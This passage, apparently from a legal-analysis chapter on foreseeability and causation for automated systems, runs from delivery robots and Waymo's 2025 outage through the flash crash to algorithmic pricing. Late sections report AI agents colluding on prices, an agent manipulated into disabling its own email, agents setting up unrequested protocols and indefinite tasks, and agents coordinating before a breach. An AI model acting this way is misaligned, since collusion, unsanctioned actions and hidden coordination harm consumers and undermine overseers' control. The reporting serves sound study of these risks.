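
A dropped kerb would be a poor place to stop under any such minimum standard. The maker's statement that the robot was only for streets with working signals may even help the man, because it shows that the maker knew the robot depended on signals and so had reason to ask what would happen without them.

### Learned models and unfamiliar inputs

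Programmers wrote the robot's crossing rule by hand, so it might not cover every situation. A learned model, by contrast, produces an output for any input. An image classifier that chooses between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" will divide 100% of the probability among those labels even if the camera shows a loose horse.

A classifier's confidence percentages can be misleadingly high. With two labels, a typical classifier computes a score for each and turns the difference between the scores, *d*, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*d*). A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that in a common type of network this difference generally keeps growing as inputs move further from the training data, so the model's confidence approaches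 100%.

Camera pictures can't move indefinitely far from the training data, since every pixel has a maximum brightness. But *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) had already shown a similar effect in pictures. Its generated images looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but leading classifiers of the time labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

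Newer models are trained on far more varied pictures and handle unfamiliar inputs better. Developers also add separate checks to flag such inputs, but the checks miss some of them. The age of the findings matters most for foreseeability, because a maker in 2026 can't claim to be surprised that its model gave a confident answer in an unfamiliar situation, even if it didn't anticipate the situation itself.

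### Sorting scenarios under ISO 21448

Unfamiliar situations are often harmless. For example, a robot may stop for a person in a dinosaur costume even if it has never encountered one before. Engineers therefore need to distinguish dangerous situations from new ones, and the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 gives them a way to do so. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because a sensor or model has reached its limits or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

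Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A pavement robot isn't a road vehicle, but the same grid works for it:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun dazzles the camera at a crossing | A pedestrian walks past in daylight |
| Unknown | The signals and street lamps fail while the robot is crossing | A man in a dinosaur costume steps out, and the robot stops |

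The aim is to shrink the hazardous column. Burton and McDermid explain that engineers look for triggering conditions, meaning situations that expose a weakness, and then either improve the design or restrict the operating conditions. Engineers must also argue that the hazards they haven't found are rare enough. The standard contains no guidance on how rare they must be, and Burton and McDermid think that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems.

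They therefore want systems to be resilient, able to cope with events that nobody foresaw, as well as robust against foreseen ones. The delivery robot could have carried a battery-powered light that came on whenever it stopped. It would probably have prevented the man's fall, and the designers could have fitted it without foreseeing a power cut. The availability of cheap, general precautions like this weakens the maker's plea that it could not have foreseen the particular situation.

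"Unknown" in the grid means unknown to the engineers doing the analysis, which is not the legal test. A team that does little research will have more unknown scenarios than a diligent one, and it would be odd if its employer had a better defence as a result.

### Estimating how many surprises remain

Engineers can estimate how often they will meet a new type of situation without knowing what it will be. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

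Suppose the maker records 100,000 encounters on the street, sorts them into types, and finds 200 types that occurred exactly once. Each of those 200 encounters would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99,999. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is therefore about 200/100,000, or 0.2%.

In general, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of encounters and *N*₁ is the number of types seen once. If a type has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from the record and then turns up next is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*, and its expected contribution to *N*₁/*N* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). These differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*), which is almost exactly 1 for a rare type, and adding up over all types gives the estimate.

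A chance of 0.2% sounds small, but a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would have about 20 unfamiliar ones tomorrow. If one in a hundred of those is dangerous, the fleet will meet a dangerous surprise about every five days. (The rule of three bounds the rate of failures, not of surprises.)

A high estimate would help a claimant, because a maker that had seen 200 types only once had good reason to expect more testing to reveal new types. If just two types had appeared only once, the estimate would be 0.002%, and the maker could more reasonably have stopped testing.

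The estimate depends on how finely the maker sorts encounters into types. If the maker counts every coat colour as a separate type, it will find many more types that occurred once. The estimate also assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones. A citywide power cut breaks that assumption, because a situation that makes up one encounter in a million over a year may make up half of that night's encounters.

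### Too rare, overlooked or unknowable

Designers can fail to provide for a situation for different reasons, and the reason affects how good an excuse they have.

The designers may have considered the situation and judged it too rare to guard against. A maker that argues this concedes that the situation was foreseeable, so it has to defend its judgement about precautions. Such a defence can succeed. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Makers of large fleets will find this defence harder to use. If a power cut catches each robot in the middle of a crossing once every ten years on average, a fleet of 5,000 will have 500 such events a year.

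The designers may instead have never considered a situation that they could have discovered. The robot's maker, for example, could have researched power cuts in an afternoon. Its ignorance is much like John's in the treadmill case, if he threw away the operating booklet without reading it.

Designers have a strong excuse when nobody could have known of the danger. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital kept glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol seeped in through cracks too fine to see and paralysed two patients. This happened in 1947, when doctors did not know that ampoules could crack in this way, so the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent. The state-of-knowledge defence in product liability rests on a similar idea.

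Designers can't excuse a failure as unforeseen once the danger is known. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The makers of a vision system sold in 2012 might fairly have said they did not know about this weakness, but makers today could not.

### How finely to describe the accident

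Whether a court finds harm foreseeable can depend on how much detail it uses to describe the harm. Anyone can foresee that a pedestrian might trip over a robot. Suppose a robot gets in a pedestrian's way on one journey in 1,000. In one in 100 of those cases the street lamps have failed, and in one in 100 of those the robot is there because the signals failed while it was crossing. All of these circumstances occur together on only one journey in 10 million. Each added detail makes the same accident look less foreseeable.

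English lawyers still argue about liability for unforeseen harm using three decisions from the 1960s. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in it, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, which it did. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make them liable for the fire, because fire was a different kind of damage.

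The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later brought their own claim and won. On the evidence in that case, a competent ship's engineer would have realised there was a small risk of fire, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had little reason to argue that fire was foreseeable, since the court might then have asked why their own men went on welding.

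In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside, and it fell down the hole and caused an explosion. The younger boy, who was eight, fell in and was severely burned. The explosion was not foreseeable, but the House of Lords described the accident more broadly, as a child being burned while playing with a paraffin lamp. That was foreseeable, so the boy won.

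In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten liquid at about 800°C. A minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically, which produced steam, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. Nobody there had any reason to know that the cover could do this. The man's lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was much the same thing, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and he lost the case.

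Both claimants were burned by something obviously hot, but the source of the danger helps explain why their cases had different results. The lamp was a known danger that behaved in an unexpected way. In the factory, the known danger of a splash had passed without hurting anyone, and an unknown danger caused the injury.

Judges can still disagree about what was foreseeable. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two teenagers jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought this kind of accident unforeseeable. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and restored the judgment in the injured boy's favour.

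The maker of a learned system will prefer a narrow description of the accident, and can always find one because a camera hardly ever takes exactly the same picture twice. If courts accepted such narrow descriptions, no accident involving a vision model would be foreseeable. *Hughes* seems the better guide to most physical injuries, because a heavy robot on a pavement is a known danger and people trip over obstacles in the dark.

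*Doughty* is more useful to a maker whose system learns to cause a different kind of harm. Suppose a household robot, trained to leave bathrooms as clean as possible, learns to mix bleach with an acidic limescale remover, and the chlorine gas poisons its owner. The maker had tested for collisions but never considered gas. The owner would probably still win, because the labels on the bottles warn against mixing them and the maker could therefore have discovered this danger, unlike the one in the *Doughty* factory.

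### When an outside event displaces the design as the cause

The robot's maker may admit that the power cut was foreseeable and still blame the electricity company. Both the power cut and the missing rule were factual causes of the man's fall, so the maker has to argue that the power cut was the only legal cause.

Courts are reluctant to accept this argument when the defendant had a duty to guard against the event that occurred. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator was liable even though the thief acted deliberately, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. Similarly, a fallback rule for lost signals is meant to handle their loss, so that loss shouldn't excuse a maker that wrote a bad rule.

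The argument is stronger when the harm is a coincidence. In *Carslogie Steamship v Royal Norwegian Government* (1952), a ship damaged in a collision sailed to the United States for repairs and met a storm on the way. The House of Lords held that the owners of the other ship did not have to pay for the storm damage. Similarly, a software fault might delay a delivery robot by ten minutes, after which a falling tree knocks it into a passer-by. The robot would have been elsewhere without the fault, but the fault did not make a falling tree more likely.

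Misuse by the robot's owner is harder to classify. If a shop sends the robot out in snow against the maker's written instructions, the maker will argue that the shop's choice relieves it of responsibility for any design fault. That argument is good if the choice was deliberate and unusual, but poor if shops do this every winter. The maker could also have programmed the robot to stay indoors when it detects snow.

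### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo had planned for traffic signals that lose power. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The company reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. When a car is uncertain, it sends a request to a remote worker to confirm whether it should go, then waits for the answer. This method had worked in smaller outages.

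Waymo had not planned adequately for many cars requesting help at once. The company has not disclosed its staffing, so the numbers here are invented, but suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. A modest increase in demand can therefore leave cars blocking the road when they would otherwise have paused only briefly.

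Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. During the outage its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

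*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage using its records.

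Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, so a court would look at how Waymo ran its fleet as well as how it designed the cars.

Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". Smith called them "unusual – but still foreseeable", and good evidence supports this view. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response. Waymo also acknowledged that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adjusting them to its current scale. Waymo could therefore have discovered the risk of a surge in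 requests, whether its engineers had overlooked it or had judged it too rare.

Suppose the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance had been harmed and sued. Waymo could blame PG&E, but handling dead signals was part of the job of its cars and remote staff, so the fire probably wouldn't displace Waymo's conduct as a legal cause. Factual cause would be harder to prove. If Waymo had reacted only when requests surged at about 5 p.m., it would have had little time to clear the street before dispatchers sent the ambulance at 5:14 p.m. But firefighters had found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. If a reasonable company would have withdrawn its cars then, Waymo had nearly three hours to do so. The patient would also have to prove that the delay made the injury worse.

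Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. According to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the company apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff. It declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The speed of these changes suggests that at least some of them were feasible before the outage, although California's rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence.

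California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes how the state also acted, with rules that let emergency officials tell a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. During the December outage, a dispatcher trying to get a Waymo car moved was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first asked companies to avoid the area of a fire.

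### Fireworks, roadworks and floods in 2026

Waymo cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of battery power while idling (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Whether December had given the company fair warning depends on how broadly the problem is described, because large numbers of stalled cars had already blocked the streets during a citywide disruption, but cars running out of power in traffic after a fireworks show was new.

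In a letter covered by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, cited both events and asked for state standards that would apply to major incidents, "planned or not". The fireworks were much easier to anticipate than a substation fire because their date was known in advance.

By then Waymo was also having trouble with a known hazard. In April and May 2026 its cars entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company updated its software in June and resumed freeway service. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closure, and six days later the DMV barred it from California's freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Someone injured in a later incident of this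 kind would have little difficulty showing that it was foreseeable, so the dispute would be about whether the June update was a reasonable response.

Whether flooding counts as unanticipated is a closer question. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. The spring recall had concerned faster roads, so Waymo could argue that slower city streets were a different situation. A court that followed *Hughes* would probably answer that floodwater was already a known danger.

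Designers who had foreseen the December power cut, and had checked that a single car could handle it, might still have missed the jams. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

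## Failures that arise from interaction between working parts

Each Waymo car that waited for a remote worker's answer in San Francisco and each delivery robot that forced a pedestrian into the road was doing what its designers intended. In such cases, a claimant can find that every part works and be unable to identify a careless act.

### Emergence in philosophy and engineering

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls the state of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and from outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. This definition is stricter than one that counts any behaviour found in no single part as emergent.

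Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of only five live squares spreads out and throws off moving fragments for hundreds of steps. Nobody knows how to read off from the rules whether it will grow for ever, so people had to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

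An outcome that is emergent by Bedau's definition can be discovered only by simulation. It may still be foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what the maker could have found out, and the maker can run the simulation. Simulating both yielding rules together on a laptop would reveal the robots' shuffle towards the kerb within minutes.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, the parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect, and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The accidents he describes usually begin with several small failures that combine.

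Nancy Leveson, an engineer, pointed out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen without any part failing, so reliable parts can still make an unsafe system. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, the touchdown sensors registered the jolt, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs unfolded normally, and the software followed its specification. Leveson concludes that investigators should ask who was responsible for how the parts fitted together, a question that is useful to a claimant who can't find a faulty part.

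AI researchers use "emergent" differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) applies it to abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, such as adding long numbers. Everything a network does comes, in a loose sense, from its weights interacting, but nobody designs or tests a single weight as a working part, so a developer surprised by a new ability has a different problem from the robot makers.

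Some of these surprises may also come from how researchers measure performance, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5^5). At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 59% of the time. A developer who recorded only whole answers would see a sudden jump, but could have anticipated it by scoring individual digits.

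### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In April 2011 a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

The new copies belonged to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, who both used simple pricing formulas. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives profnath's price as 99.83% of bordeebook's. Bordeebook's was 1.270589 times profnath's, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

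Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath.

Prices rose because the two sellers applied their rules in turn. If profnath's price is *p*, bordeebook moves to 1.270589*p*, and profnath then moves to 0.9983 times that, or about 1.268*p*. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At one round a day, a $40 book would pass $1 million in about six weeks. When profnath was asking $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds take that to $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that bordeebook reached on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and cut its price.

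Opacity can't explain this failure, because each rule is a single multiplication. The situation was also ordinary, as online sellers commonly face rivals that sell the same book and use their own pricing programs. Neither seller could easily claim to be surprised that the other's prices tracked its own, since its own program tracked the other's prices.

The case also fails Bedau's strict test for emergence, because the formula gives the price on any future day without a simulation. It is emergent only in the broader sense that neither rule alone makes the price keep rising. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic, but each seller knew only one of them.

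Removing either rule would have stopped the rise, so both were factual causes. Profnath's rule is an odd cause, since it always set a price just below bordeebook's. But if profnath had kept its price fixed, bordeebook would have stopped at 27% above it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that attribution collapses when nobody can disentangle what a person and an AI system each contributed. In this case each seller's contribution is clear, but there is still no obvious way to say how much of the 23 million dollars each caused, which is a problem for any formula that apportions causation.

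Given profnath's rule, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise, because 1/0.9983 is roughly 1.0017. Either seller could have protected itself without knowing this, by setting its program never to charge more than $500 for a textbook.

### Why tests of the parts do not cover the whole

A seller that had tested its pricing program alone would have found nothing wrong, and larger firms with much better tests face the same difficulty. If a system has 20 components, each of which fails at most once in 10,000 uses, the chance that at least one fails in a given use is at most 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The accident rate can be higher than that, because accidents can also happen when no component fails. The two pricing programs, for example, made no arithmetic errors, but the price still went wrong every day.

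Testing combinations of components takes much more work than testing each component alone. A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and, in total, more than a million groups of two or more. Each group may also behave differently in rain, under heavy load or after an update.

Three parts can fail together even if every pair passes its tests. Suppose the first of three sellers bases its price for a book on the second's, the second on the third's, and the third on the first's. In any pair, only one program follows the other, so prices settle at once. With all three running, the dependencies form a loop, and the price can climb as it did for the book about flies.

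If engineers arrange 20 components in a chain, so that each affects only the next, they have only 19 connections to check. They can also simulate the whole system, as Bedau's definition suggests they may have to. Both methods need someone with access to all the parts, so when nobody has tested the parts together, who could have done so matters a good deal when assigning responsibility. Profnath and bordeebook were strangers with no reason to show each other their formulas, and Amazon was the only firm in a position to watch both prices as they rose.

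### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of them within another fifteen. No news explained it. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

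Traders were already nervous that day, and there were few buyers. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company set the program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

Trading volume is normally a fair sign of how many contracts a market can absorb. It was less reliable here because high-frequency traders, who were among the first buyers, soon began selling to each other. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they avoid holding much. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

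Some invented figures illustrate the effect on the selling program. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investors have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were left, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the securities' starting prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to near $40 within minutes.

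Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the contract and found that high-frequency traders kept to the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Those traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This fits the idea that the market failed even though its parts worked as usual.

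The selling program is harder to call blameless, because it ignored the price. The regulators noted that the same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts, using manual trading and programs that considered price and time. So the crash is a less pure case of emergence than the book, and a court might well have found carelessness in one of its parts.

### The dispute over who caused the crash

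CME, the exchange that ran the E-mini market, soon objected to the regulators' account. In a reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes, it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. This objection is weak because the regulators argued that much of the volume came from traders passing contracts back and forth, and because even a small act can be a factual cause.

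Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence for a different mechanism. Traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying in one and selling in another. When that trading broke down, the large seller could sell only to the buyers who remained in a single market.

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. Sarao had modified a trading program to place four to six very large sell orders just far enough from the market price to avoid being filled. Other traders could see these orders and might conclude that prices were about to fall. The CFTC alleged that the program ran for more than two hours before the crash, put close to $200 million of pressure on the price, and contributed to the conditions that led to the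 crash.

In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this using millisecond data on every order in the E-mini market. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the going price, as the charges implied, but such build-ups had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause, and that the nervous market and the fund's program were enough to explain the crash.

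Aldrich and colleagues also hedge this conclusion, because nobody can rerun the day and only the trading firms know how their programs worked. If some of those programs reacted to sell orders far from the market price, Sarao might have contributed to the crash. They think any of millions of actions could have set off the fall in such an unstable market. A replay test of the flash crash would need the programs of all the firms that traded that afternoon.

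The prosecution did not resolve any of this. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and had admitted its allegations, including successful manipulation on the day of the crash, in a proposed civil settlement that sought more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

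An admission in a settlement shows what a defendant agreed to, and no court heard the economists argue over causation. Spoofing is also an offence whether or not a crash follows. The authorities could hold Sarao responsible because they could prove what he intended. Nobody could do that for the two booksellers or for most firms whose programs interact badly.

### Pricing programs that learn

The booksellers wrote their own rules, but pricing programs can also arrive at high prices when nobody has written a rule that leads there. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had two programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of the profit it could expect from each price, given the last prices both had charged, and updated the table by trial and error. With 15 possible prices,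 there were 225 combinations of last prices and 3,375 entries per table.

The programs' profits ended up about 85% of the way from what competing rivals would earn in such a market to what a single owner of both products would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the two programs could communicate only through their prices.

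The effect weakened as sellers joined, to 64% with three and 56% with four. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, far too long for a shop that changes its prices once a day. The result also depends on the learning method. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024) that programs set prices much closer to competitive levels if they also estimate what they would have earned at the prices they didn't try. A firm's choice of learning method therefore affects how its program will interact with others, and the firm could test the alternatives in advance.

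Language models need far fewer rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the price history, its own notes and instructions to maximise long-run profit. Both agents' prices rose above the competitive level.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they warned the agent against anything that would undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that lower prices usually sell more units. The first version led to higher prices, and further tests suggested that avoiding a price war was part of the reason. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the prices are little guide to how current agents behave. But firms have had notice since the study that instructions a shopkeeper could write in good faith can have this effect.

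There is less evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and inferred from changes in pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. An inspector who examined one station's software, or watched it compete against a human manager, would have found no problem.

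### Language-model agents on a shared server

Agents built on language models have many more ways to interact than pricing programs, which affect each other only through price. These agents can send each other messages, run code and change files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six such agents with email accounts, lasting memory and access to their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

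Most of the eleven failures they describe involve a person manipulating one agent. In the first, for example, a researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to disable its own email program to protect a secret. The agent itself did the wrong thing, so the failure isn't emergent in the sense of arising from a bad combination of working parts.

Their experiments on loops are closer to a failure caused by interaction. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a recurring task to check for new messages indefinitely.

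Each agent followed its instruction correctly at every step. An instruction to reply to every message is harmless when a person is at the other end, because people eventually stop replying. Two agents with that instruction will keep exchanging messages at a steady rate. With three agents that each answer every message from the others, each message brings two replies, so a single message leads to 1,024 replies in the tenth round.

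The finding is limited as evidence because the researchers induced the loop on purpose and the cost was small. They got the idea from an earlier incident in which an owner shut down an agent to stop what looked like an endless exchange, but a person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but corrected the mistake within about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and their design doesn't measure how often they do. They do cite earlier work that found circular exchanges in seven systems for running several agents together.

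More serious coordination has happened outside a staged experiment. In 2026 it emerged that separately run OpenAI agents had coordinated before a breach of another firm. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) thought this raised the risk of AI escaping human control.

### Whether emergence is foreseeable as a class

Nobody predicted that a textbook would be priced at $23 million, or the minute at which the E-mini would collapse. But there are good arguments on both sides about whether the people involved could have foreseen failures of that general type.

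The best evidence that such cascades could be foreseen is the five-second pause in trading, which CME had installed before the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was meant to stop one set of automatic orders from triggering the next. The pause took effect if those orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. The exchange had clearly foreseen cascades, though it didn't know which trader would start one or when. Perrow's book had been in print for 26 years by then. On this view, anyone who connects a program to others that react to it should expect feedback and set a general limit, such as a maximum price, a cap on the rate of sales, or a number of messages after which an agent must stop and ask its owner.

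Aldrich and colleagues give the opposite answer for Sarao. They argue that even if the crash would not have happened without his spoofing, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen this effect. If knowing that interacting programs can go wrong were enough to make a cascade foreseeable, every participant could have foreseen every cascade, and foreseeability would help a court as little as it did with the household robot.

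The two answers conflict less than they appear to, because they concern people in different positions. CME could see every order and halt the market, while a single trader could see only what the exchange published and halt only its own program. It seems fair to expect the exchange to plan for cascades in general, and a trader to plan for what its own program might do when prices or volumes go far outside their normal range. By that standard, the fund company is easier to fault than the high-frequency traders, because it chose a program that would keep selling at any price.

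The kind of harm still matters. A bookseller that leaves its program without a maximum price can foresee an absurd price, and perhaps a customer who pays it by mistake, but not much else. Agents that can send email, spend money and run code can cause a much wider range of foreseeable harm, so an owner who lets them instruct each other without any limit has a weaker excuse.

People can also introduce general limits before they understand the failure. The pause of May 2010 had protected only the futures market, and trading in Accenture had no equivalent. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt in trading for any large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes, more than three months before regulators published their report on what had caused the crash.

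## Dividing causation among interacting parts

Both booksellers' pricing rules were but-for causes of the $23 million price, but in some interactions the but-for test identifies no cause. Suppose three firms each run a software agent on the same server, which crashes if its load exceeds 100. The agents start their jobs at the same moment, and each job adds a load of 60. The total is 180, so the server crashes. If any one job were removed, the load would still be 120, so no single job is a but-for cause of the crash.

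Agent A's owner can point out that without A the load would still have been 120, which is enough for a crash. The owners of B and C can make the same point. By the but-for test, none of the agents caused the crash, even though nothing else was running. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because more causes were present than the outcome needed.

If the server's capacity is 150, the difficulty disappears. Any two agents add only 120, so removing any one of the three would have prevented the crash, which makes each a but-for cause.

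The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, known as NESS, for such cases. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. With a capacity of 100, the server crashes under A and B together but not under B alone, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, B and C are also causes.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

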